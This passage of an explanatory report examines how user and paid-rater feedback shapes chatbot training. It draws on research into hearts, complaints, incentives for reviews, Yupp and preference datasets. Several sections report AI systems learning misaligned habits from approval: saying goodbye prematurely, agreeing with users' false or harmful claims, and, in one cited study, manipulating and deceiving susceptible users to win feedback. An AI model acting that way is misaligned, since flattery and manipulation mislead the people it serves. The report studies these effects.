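People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase was 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, and about 2,080 more of those replies contained "bye".

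Han and colleagues also found that the reward model gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The helpfulness score came from a different reward model, fitted to the judgments of trained annotators, so some users may have disagreed that the friendlier chatbot was less helpful, though they probably didn't benefit when it said goodbye too early.

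### Learning from complaints

Written complaints contain more information than clicks, but researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them. Liu, Zhang and Choi took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o mini write two replacements for each, one from scratch and one after reading the complaint. GPT-4o mini was stronger than most of the models that had written the original answers. A reward model then compared the two replacements. In the data from Chatbot Arena, it preferred the one informed by the complaint only 48% of the time, even when it could see the complaint.

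They also trained two small models on replacement answers of each kind. Using the complaints usually raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, but lowered them in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

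Praise was no safer to train on. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on Chatbot Arena some users praised the model for breaking its safety rules. A developer that rewarded every answer followed by "great job" would train the model to break those rules more often.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful but AI judges often fail to recognize the improvements it produces. They collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large and a small model each revise the original answers, once with the complaint and once without it. An AI judge then decided whether each revision had fixed the issue. In a separate test, the judge saw both revisions and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column below covers only cases where the revision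 made with feedback had fixed the issue and the other had not.

| Model revising the answer | Issues fixed without feedback | Issues fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

So the judge often rated an answer that hadn't dealt with the complaint as equal to or better than one that had. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that improvements in style skewed its ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi also relied on automatic scoring, so their discouraging results may partly reflect the same weakness.

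The figures for fixed issues are less reliable than they appear. When people checked 63 of the judge's decisions on real conversations, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the user's complaint defines the issue. If a user insists that antibiotics cure colds, a revision that agrees addresses the feedback but makes the answer worse.

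A second experiment avoids that circularity. The researchers took strong answers to difficult prompts, many of them about programming or mathematics, and added errors, such as reversing a condition in a program. They then had a model write the feedback a user might give. The large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with that feedback and 86.3% without it. Kappa was 0.81 here, so the measurement is much more trustworthy, although the complaints were artificial.

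They also tested how much detail the models needed in feedback. For the large model, explaining the solution raised the share of errors fixed by about 9 percentage points, identifying only the problem raised it by 6, and saying only "this is wrong" raised it by 3. For the small model, the gains were 32, 17 and 10 points. A thumbs-down without a comment resembles the least detailed feedback, so it may have some value if the user is right.

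Filtering removed a lot of the real feedback. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest were more like the request for vegan pasta, which could help a chatbot adapt to one person but shouldn't change its answers for others.

### Training on user conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise individual answers, but did not train them. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When a WildChat user had asked for an improvement, the model rewrote its answer accordingly, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new version to the old one. They also gave it a summary of each user's apparent tastes.

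An AI judge compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies in conversations held back from training. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. After training on answers rewritten without the user's comments, it won 46.3% of the time, and after training on answers that used them, it won 52.0%. So the comments account for less than a third of the improvement. In a separate check, ten people each judged 50 pairs of replies and preferred the model trained on comments to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

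The feedback needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard bad rewrites and other low-quality examples, and without this step the gain on real conversations fell from about 23 points to 2.5. Reward models depend on preference labels, so in this experiment the users' comments supplemented conventional feedback rather than replacing it. Comments from 1,268 people also produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people, which fits the earlier concern about a few raters supplying most of the labels.

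Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a follow-up without rewriting the answer or using a reward model. They compare how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message. The training signal for a word is

ln(probability after reading the follow-up / probability before)

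In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words from 50% to 10%, the training signal for those words is ln(0.10/0.50), or about −1.6, and training makes them less likely in future. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would hardly have moved and the model would have learned almost nothing. The researchers therefore don't have to decide whether a change of subject means approval.

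The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on five tests of writing, following instructions, reasoning and knowledge. When it was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its largest gain was 1.4 points, and its score on difficult math and coding tasks fell by 0.6. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one test and lost 1.2 on another. The method also adapted quickly to individual tastes, but other AI models played the users in those experiments.

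Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method trains the model to give each user whatever that user values. They warn that this could include misleading or unsafe answers, since the method can't distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones. Their results and those of Jin and colleagues show that user conversations can improve a model. But neither team compared organic feedback with paid labels that cost the same to obtain and process, so the results don't show that user conversations are better value than paid labels.

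### Approval now and benefit later

Even users who give honest, careful feedback usually do so before they find out whether the answer helped. Suppose someone has quarreled with a friend and asks a chatbot who was right. The chatbot takes their side and drafts an angry message. They feel understood, press thumbs-up and send the message. A week later they regret sending it, but the developer's records still contain the thumbs-up.

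Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They used AI to identify conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

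When people had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", the conversations got a lower share of thumbs-up than average. The share was above average when people had adopted false beliefs and begun to act on them, and most of these people still held those beliefs. It seems that users can report harm through their ratings if they notice it in time, but may otherwise reward it.

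Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more challenging answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Perhaps people who confide in a chatbot are generous with their ratings. The pattern held across different subjects, however, so higher approval for emotional topics does not fully explain it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with simulated users that training on approval can reward models for pleasing susceptible users.

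Paying contractors for the ratings would not solve this problem, because they never learn how a stranger's quarrel turned out. The developer would have to ask the user again later, once the user knows the outcome.

Some developers look at whether people come back. At Meta, users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, for example a return rate of about 42% instead of 40%. At Google, a programmer's average tone correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they used the assistant again in the following weeks.

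People can also keep returning to an AI without benefiting from it. Sharma and colleagues found people who asked Claude for guidance on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Someone like that may come back every day, and a developer that measured success by return visits would count them among its most satisfied users.

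## What changes when volunteers are offered a reward?

A developer that gets feedback from too few users could offer a reward for it, such as extra messages or a few cents. Some people who had never rated an answer might start, and existing raters might rate differently. Online reviews provide the closest evidence of what would happen. Most people who review a job or a holiday rental do it for free, and some websites have offered rewards to people who don't leave reviews.

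Unpaid reviews of books, films and doctors tend to be very positive or, less often, very negative, with few in between. But when researchers require people to review a product, most ratings are moderate, according to *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018). People with strong feelings apparently need less encouragement to write.

Suppose that without a reward, 30% of a chatbot's users with strong feelings rate it, but only 5% of the rest do. With a reward, these figures rise to 50% and 40%.

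| | Love it (5 stars) | Find it fine (3 stars) | Hate it (1 star) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 200 | 700 | 100 | 3.20 |
| Those who rate it without a reward | 60 | 35 | 30 | 3.48 |
| Those who rate it with a reward | 100 | 280 | 50 | 3.23 |

The volunteers' ratings make the chatbot look better than it is because more users love it than hate it. If 100 users loved it and 200 hated it, and people volunteered at the same rates as before, the ratings would make it look worse than it is. Volunteers would give it an average of 2.52, while the average across all users would be 2.80. In both cases, a reward helps by bringing in people with moderate opinions.

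### Reviewing an employer

Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously review their employers, rewards contributors with information. Visitors can look at three items, such as salaries or reviews, but must then contribute something to see more. Marinescu and colleagues, two of whom worked for Glassdoor, compared reviews people wrote when they reached this limit with reviews people posted without being asked. They used 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016.

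Of the reviews that people wrote to gain access, 6.4% gave one star and 26.2% gave five. Voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five, after adjusting for the reviewer's age, sex, education and time in the job, and for the employer's size. These differences partly cancel out in the average, which was only 0.035 stars higher for voluntary reviews.

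Even that small difference changed the order of some industries. Advertising and marketing ranked above consulting in the voluntary reviews but below it in the others. A job seeker who saw only voluntary reviews might choose the wrong field.

This comparison can't show which reviews were more accurate. Someone who only wants to see a salary might click three stars to get past the barrier, which would make the rewarded reviews look moderate even if the reviewers' opinions weren't. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only reviews with every rating filled in. Visitors could also submit their own salary instead of a review, so even the rewarded reviewers had some choice. Some of the "voluntary" reviewers had reached the limit on an earlier visit and come back to write.

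Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 639 people who also had a job elsewhere. Everyone got 20 cents for a short survey. The researchers told half of them to rate their main employer and asked the other half whether they wanted to. They also randomly offered some people an extra 5 or 15 cents for the rating, and told others that their rating would help people make informed decisions about where to work.

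The compulsory ratings with no reward or appeal averaged 4.02 stars. The researchers treated these as the best available measure of what the whole group thought. The table compares them with the ratings of people who had a choice.

| What people with a choice were offered | Share who gave a rating | Difference from compulsory ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% | −0.57 stars |
| 5 cents | No meaningful increase | −0.29 stars |
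| 15 cents | 83.9% | −0.30 stars |
| An appeal to help others | 81.5% | +0.05 stars |

Without a reward, volunteers rated their employers about 0.6 stars lower. With the larger payment, the gap roughly halved and more people took part. The smaller payment narrowed the gap by about as much, but participation didn't rise significantly. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the smaller payment changed which people were willing to give a rating without changing how many did.

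The experiment is weaker evidence for payment than these averages suggest. Only 36 people chose to give a rating without a reward, and 47 chose to give one for 15 cents. The gap shrank by 0.28 stars, but the standard error of that reduction, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance.

The original gap is probably too large as well. If two-thirds of a group average 3.45 stars and the whole group averages 4.02, the remaining third would have to average 5.2, which is impossible on a five-star scale. So some of the gap must come from chance differences between the groups, or from people rating more generously when they have no choice about whether to rate.

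The appeal to help others attracted people who were happier with their employers, but it also made people rate more harshly. Among people who had to give a rating, those who had read the appeal gave fewer stars, perhaps because they worried about sending a stranger to a bad workplace. The two effects happened to cancel out, leaving an average close to the compulsory one. They might not cancel out when people rate a chatbot.

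On average, volunteers' ratings were slightly too positive on Glassdoor and considerably too negative on Mechanical Turk. The habits in the chatbot example can't explain the Mechanical Turk result, because most of those workers liked their employers. Unless the difference was due to chance, unhappy workers must have been more willing than happy ones to give a rating. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that some companies encourage their staff to post good reviews on Glassdoor, which they can't do on Mechanical Turk. The abstract of the published article, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, instead emphasizes that voluntary ratings were more extreme in both settings.

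To correct unpaid ratings, a developer would therefore have to find out which of its own users stay silent and what they think, rather than subtract a standard amount.

### A coupon for silent guests

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes a much larger experiment in which Airbnb, a website for short-term rentals, tried to reach such people. Fradkin and Holtz both worked for the company for part of the time they were writing the paper. Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb emailed a reminder to guests who had stayed somewhere with no reviews and hadn't written one after about eight or nine days. For a random half of about 655,000 properties, the email also offered a $25 coupon toward another stay in return for a review.

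The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24.2% to 37.0% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The share of reviews with positive wording also fell, from 94.1% to 93.2%.

If the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have written anyway, the published figures imply that the extra reviewers gave an average of 4.28 stars. About half of them gave five stars, more than a third gave four, and only 4% gave one or two. The coupon reduced the bias mostly by attracting guests who had enjoyed their stay or found it mediocre.

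Many bad stays went unreviewed even with the coupon. Guests who reviewed were less likely to have complained to Airbnb than guests who didn't review. One possible reason is that a discount on another Airbnb stay is worth little to someone who never wants to use Airbnb again. The most disappointed chatbot users have the least use for free messages, so rewarding feedback with messages may have the same weakness, while cash would not.

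The coupon was also an expensive way to get reviews. Of every 1,000 guests offered it, 370 wrote a review, but about 242 would have done so anyway. If all 370 used their coupons, each extra review would have cost Airbnb about $72 in discounts. The company had already limited the waste by waiting a week before making the offer. But if users learned that waiting would earn them a reward, some might hold back feedback until they were offered one.

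### When less biased feedback doesn't help

Airbnb wanted reviews to help future guests choose. Fradkin and Holtz found that an extra review led to 7% more views of a property and 9% more bookings over the next 120 days. But the bookings were for shorter stays, so the total number of nights and the revenue did not change detectably.

The new guests weren't any happier with their choices, and there was no sign that they were better matched with properties. Their complaint rate was about the same, and their ratings were 0.006 stars lower for properties in the coupon group. They also spent slightly fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, 5.51 instead of 5.59. These differences are tiny, and the researchers suggest that the ratings might be lower partly because later guests were offered the coupon too.

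One of the two main reasons Fradkin and Holtz give is that most of these properties would soon have had a review anyway. In the group without coupons, 73% eventually got one, compared with 78% in the group with coupons, and the typical first review arrived only six days later. The coupon therefore mostly gave guests information sooner, rather than information they would never have had.

Airbnb's way of displaying ratings also meant future guests could rarely tell that the extra reviewers had given more critical ratings. Guests could read a review immediately, but they saw a star rating only after a property had three ratings. Airbnb then rounded the average to the nearest half star, so averages of 4.48 and 4.41 both appeared as 4.5.

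Feedback is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a developer asks users to compare a short style of answer with a long one. Volunteers prefer the short style 62% of the time, while a broader group attracted by a reward prefers it 57% of the time. The reward removes a five-percentage-point bias, but the developer will favor short answers either way.

Training makes the size of such a lead matter even less, so a bias does much more damage if it changes which style raters prefer. Under the same idealized rule as in the antibiotics example, the model would use the short style 99% of the time if trained on the volunteers' labels and 94% of the time if trained on the broader group's.

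A reward that attracts more typical users is most valuable when opinion is closely divided, as it was for some industries on Glassdoor and for many pairs in the preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined. A developer could ask for unpaid feedback first, then pay for more feedback on questions where the result is close or where it has reason to think that users who didn't respond disagree with those who did.

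A company that rewards feedback also needs to record it in enough detail. If a chatbot offers only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, a user who finds an answer acceptable but dull must choose one or the other, so the rating hides the moderate opinions that rewards tend to attract. Discussing their own results, Fradkin and Holtz similarly suggest that rewards might work better if Airbnb displayed ratings more precisely, which it later began to do, paid only for informative reviews, or focused the rewards on properties whose quality was uncertain.

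### When the reward changes the rating

A reward may also affect what people say. Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif found in 2021 that offering people a reward can make their reviews more positive. This and the Airbnb result can both be true, because the average rating depends on who writes as well as how generously they rate. A coupon could lower the average by attracting less satisfied guests, even if it also makes every guest rate a little more generously.

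In the Airbnb experiment, the average fell, so the first effect must have been larger, but the second could still have been present. For instance, if the coupon had made everyone who was offered it 0.05 stars more generous, the extra reviewers' real opinion would have averaged about 4.13 stars rather than 4.28. Fradkin and Holtz can't separate the two effects because they don't know what each guest would have written without a coupon.

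Marinescu and colleagues could separate the effect of payment on who gives a rating from its effect on how people rate, because some people in their experiment had to give a rating whether or not they were paid extra. Among these people, the extra 15 cents changed the average by only 0.001 stars, so in that experiment money seems to have affected only who gave a rating. But such a small payment from a researcher was unlikely to make people feel more warmly toward their employer.

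The source of the money could matter more. A buyer who gets a rebate from a seller may return the favor with a better review. Fradkin and Holtz credit this point to research by Luís Cabral and Lingfang Li (2015) on eBay rebates. Even an honest buyer may find it easier to forgive late delivery after just receiving $2 from the seller.

At Glassdoor and Airbnb, the reward came from the website rather than from the employer or host being reviewed. A developer that gives users free messages for rating its chatbot is more like a seller who rewards buyers for reviewing its product. Users may press thumbs-up more often out of gratitude, and the developer could mistake this for an improvement in the chatbot.

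The developer can avoid much of this problem by asking users to compare two answers. If both come from the developer, a grateful user has no reason to favor one over the other. If one comes from a competitor, the developer can hide which company made each. Comparisons don't show whether users are satisfied at all. To find that out, the developer could have an independent company ask the question and pay the reward.

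Sellers who pay for reviews may also choose when to pay. On Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, offering a rebate for a review could be a sign of quality, according to research that Fradkin and Holtz cite. Sellers with good products have more to gain from honest reviews. A developer could accidentally create a similar bias if it offered credits only after conversations that seemed to have gone well. Offering them after a random sample of conversations would prevent this.

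### Yupp's credits

Yupp tried to build a business on paying ordinary users to compare answers from AI models. It opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a question and saw answers from at least two of more than 500 models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They chose the best answer, gave reasons, and earned credits. Yupp planned to sell the data to AI developers.

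Asking a question on Yupp cost 50 credits by default, and new users got some credits for signing up, according to Bankless' *yupp a refreshing take on train to earn*. Users could spend the credits they earned on more questions, much as Glassdoor's visitors contributed reviews to see more salaries. They could also exchange credits for dollars or cryptocurrency. Yupp was paying for opinions about other companies' models, so users had little reason to praise any particular answer in return.

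Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* describes the rewards. After each comparison, the user scratched a digital card that usually revealed between 0 and 250 credits. A thousand credits were worth $1, and users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. Its reporter made $6 in about half an hour but estimated that most people would earn between $1 and $5 an hour.

That half hour suggests how fast the scheme encouraged people to work. If the $6 came entirely from cards worth at most 250 credits, the reporter completed at least 24 comparisons, averaging no more than 75 seconds each. In that time, a user has to type a question, wait for two answers, read them and explain a choice. The pace was slower if some of the credits came from signing up or other bonuses.

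Yupp said that better feedback earned more credits. The reporter found the amounts hard to predict, but noticed that choosing more of the suggested reasons, such as clarity or depth, seemed to earn more. If so, users could raise their pay by calling an answer clear, creative and accurate when they had noticed only that it was clear. Planet Hunters workers who earned 2 cents per mark had a similar incentive, and they drew too many marks.

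The credits may also have changed the questions people asked. Yupp hoped to learn what people wanted from AI in everyday life, but someone who wants another scratch card has to think of something to ask. Yupp suggested questions to its users, and the reporter advised readers to try programming, images and logic puzzles because these seemed to pay better. A person might compare two answers to a logic puzzle honestly and carefully without caring about either, and a developer would learn little from that comparison about what its own users need.

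Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, acknowledged that one user's feedback might be unreliable but said that combining data from millions of people would produce a powerful signal. Combining data can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that many users share, such as a preference for the answer that takes less time to read.

Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026, less than ten months after its launch, according to the newsletter writer Nico in *Paid to use AI*. It had 1.3 million sign-ups and several AI developers as customers, and collected millions of preferences a month. The number of sign-ups may overstate how many people were interested in comparing answers, since Yupp gave new users free credits and existing users a bonus for recruiting others. It also doesn't measure how many people rated answers after their first day.

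Gupta said that Yupp's main service had not attracted enough demand and that the market had changed. A report of the closure on the website Infinity Compliance quotes his view that the future belongs to "agentic systems", models that use tools and other software to carry out tasks. Choosing between two chat replies is a poor test of such a system. If an agent spends an hour booking a trip or repairing a program, the user needs to check whether the flights are right or the program works.

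The founders also mentioned how quickly models had improved, according to Powered by AI's *Yupp.ai shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto’s Chris Dixon*. As models get better, ordinary users may find it harder to tell which of two answers is more accurate. According to the same report, developers were still spending heavily on feedback but preferred to hire specialists. The high rates for lawyers and doctors also suggest this preference. Nico adds that people may have grown tired of reading several answers to every question.

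None of these explanations shows whether Yupp's data was good. Developers might turn down accurate data because they need judgments of something else or already get enough comparisons from their own users. They might also buy poor data for a while before noticing its faults. A search found no published study of Yupp's comparisons, and neither the number of users nor the closure shows how carefully people read the answers or whether the credits changed their choices.

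Yupp could have tested this by randomly giving some users larger rewards than others and comparing their choices on the same pairs of answers.

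## Do paid raters and unpaid users prefer different answers?

Without a randomized experiment, researchers can still compare existing labels from paid and unpaid raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used the same AI grader to examine three public datasets: Chatbot Arena (votes by unpaid users), Anthropic's HH-RLHF (choices by paid crowdworkers), and Meta's Community Alignment (choices by paid raters from five countries).

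The researchers wanted to know whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They kept only conversations in which the user had made some claim, and the grader placed each answer on a scale from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). Suppose a user says they were right to read their sister's diary and asks how to bring up what they found. An answer that objects to the snooping would score 0, one that gives advice without mentioning it would score 4, and "You had every right to look" would score 6. For each dataset, the researchers then calculated

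gap = share of pairs where the preferred answer is more agreeable − share where it is less agreeable

The last column of the table covers only moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Overall gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (unpaid) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
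| HH-RLHF (paid) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment (paid) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, Arena's unpaid voters did not favor agreeable answers more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. Excluding ties, both groups chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. The small difference between the Arena and HH-RLHF gaps depends on the grader. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the gap was larger for Arena (10.2 points) than for HH-RLHF (7.1), while with Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 9.2 for both. With all three graders, the difference between the two paid datasets was larger than the difference between HH-RLHF and Arena.

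The last column looks much worse for unpaid feedback. It covers cases where agreement can do harm, such as telling someone they were right to mistreat a relative. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't say how many comparisons these three figures are based on, only that each is based on more than 100. With 100 comparisons, each figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the difference between Arena and HH-RLHF would be borderline statistically significant.

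Dividing the data in other ways gives different results. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5 points), while the paid raters preferred the more agreeable one (+6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment). When a mistake could do more harm, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

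Agreeing with a user is often right, so the researchers also measured how often answers agreed wrongly. Preferred answers did so more often than rejected ones by only 2.0 points in Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to dispute a claim they should have accepted, by 4.1, 2.5 and 0.7 points respectively. So some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement was a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

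Even these figures are uncertain, because the graders often disagreed about what counted as wrongful agreement. On pairs that all three graded, the default grader found it in 42% of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%.

### Payment is one difference among many

The two paid datasets differ from each other, which suggests that payment isn't the main influence on these preferences. The way their makers collected them suggests several reasons for the difference. The details of Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which also compares it with HH-RLHF.

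| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anyone who visits the site | 115 crowdworkers | 3,603 people hired through a labeling platform |
| Pay | None | Paid | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country |
| Task | Vote for the better answer | Choose the more helpful answer, as if they had written the request | Choose one of four answers, after training |
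| Answers | Two, usually from different models | Two | Four, most of them designed to reflect different values |
| Language | Almost all English in the graded sample | English | 66% of comparisons not in English |

Arena, as the site is now called, is open to everyone from students to AI researchers, and makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Its voters choose what to ask and when to leave. Community Alignment's raters had to pass attention tests, and people checked their written explanations. Their small gap could come from good pay, training, supervision or the kind of people hired.

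Language is probably not the reason, because the gap was even smaller, at 0.7 points, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at English conversations in Community Alignment. But the prompts also differed. Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seemed unwilling to hear criticism. Whether the same person votes for agreement might depend on how angry the message was.

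The answers themselves may matter just as much, because raters can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, researchers can't tell from people's choices who wanted a religious one.

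To measure this problem, they surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the dataset's five countries. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 leading models gave answers in English that matched only 41% of those preferences. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked a single model to write several answers representing diverse values. In experiments where an AI judge chose the preferred answers, models trained on answers produced this way learned to favor the chosen values, while models trained on ordinary answers hardly changed.

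This method may also have reduced the gap in Community Alignment. Four replies can express different values while all agreeing with the user equally, which would help explain why 70% of the pairs were ties. Raters who prefer flattery have little chance to show it when every reply is equally flattering.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the contrast depends partly on who judges, what examples they see and what instructions they get. That is plausible, but the data can't show how much each factor matters. Three of them helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the analysis.

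Researchers could use Community Alignment's existing labels to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. Its raters judged answers both to prompts they had written and to prompts the study's researchers had supplied. Comparing the two sets of judgments would hold the raters and their pay constant, although the prompts would still differ.

### Jokes, refusals and length

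In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features of answers other than agreement in seven preference datasets. They found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the paid raters in HH-RLHF and the multi-country PRISM dataset disliked them.

Here the unpaid people liked jokes and the paid people didn't, but payment may not be the reason. Reddit users read comments partly for fun, so they may want jokes. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion, as some of PRISM's participants did, probably wants a more serious answer.

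Movva and colleagues also found that Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples in Arena's data, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. So a developer may be able to correct a known fault in unpaid votes without replacing them all with paid labels.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that paid raters also scored models lower for refusing and for using phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Longer answers got higher ratings, even though the researchers had told the models to use no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the raters. Together, the features the researchers examined explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

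### Where the rankings differ

Developers can also use preference data to rank whole models, and may choose which model to release based on that ranking. PRISM provides an early comparison between paid raters and Chatbot Arena's voters. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour to talk with 21 models and rate their answers on a sliding scale. They then applied the same ranking method to PRISM's ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some open models, such as the small Zephyr-7B, did significantly better.

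Kirk and colleagues suggest three explanations: the topics, the range of people taking part, and the incentives of the task. Their data supports the first. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics but not in the open conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Arena's users asked more often for help with tasks such as programming, so the two rankings might have differed even if the same people had produced both.

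The ranking also depended on who gave the ratings. The model Mistral-7B rose seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Africa. Even random groups of 100 participants ranked the top ten models quite differently. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of beating three others chosen at random, so a model can rank first even when participants disagree a lot about which is best.

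These models are now obsolete, but Prolific has since used paid raters to compare newer ones in an evaluation called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and politics, paid them £9 an hour, and weighted the results to match census data. Each person talked with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose the better one. An AI system warned people who made little effort, and Prolific removed fewer than 1.6% of them after repeated warnings.

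HUMAINE's paid raters ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first out of 28 models, as Chatbot Arena's unpaid users had after its release in March 2025. But HUMAINE's lower rankings depended on who was judging. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

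Petrova and two colleagues criticize Arena for relying on voters who choose to take part and often judge after only a short exchange. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants and would benefit if developers trusted unpaid votes less. Groups disagree on paid panels, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups within Arena's unpaid votes also differ about which of two models is better.

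A later update makes the age differences look less important for any single label. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. Age can still affect the rankings if many models have similar win rates. Suppose a model beats the average opponent 52% of the time among younger people and 48% among older people. It could drop several places between the two groups, yet knowing a rater's age would barely help predict a particular vote.

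Prolific also reports that raters rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that their combined judgments would still teach a model to be sycophantic. This could happen if the two answers in many pairs were similar in substance, so that a slight preference for flattery decided which one raters chose.

### When a small tilt grows in training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared labels but did not train models on them, and the effect of training on labels that differ by a few points can vary widely. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect depends partly on how often the model agreed with users before training. Under the idealized rule described earlier, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is now the difference in the reward model's scores and a small λ means heavy training.

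The table applies this rule with λ = 0.1, assuming that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. Its two levels of tilt are close to what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when ties are left out.

| Agreeing answers before training | After training, if 52.5% of labels favor agreement | After training, if 59% of labels favor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 97% |
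| 10% | 23% | 81% |
| 1% | 3% | 28% |

These aren't forecasts for models trained on those datasets, where much of the agreement was appropriate. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to favor agreement even when a user is wrong. This could happen even with good labels, if users are usually right and raters prefer answers that confirm it.

With light training, the change in the share of agreeing answers is approximately

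p(1 − p) × gap/λ

where p is the share before training. The first part of the formula is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The same labels therefore have about 25 times as much effect on a model that is undecided about whether to correct the user as on one that almost always does.

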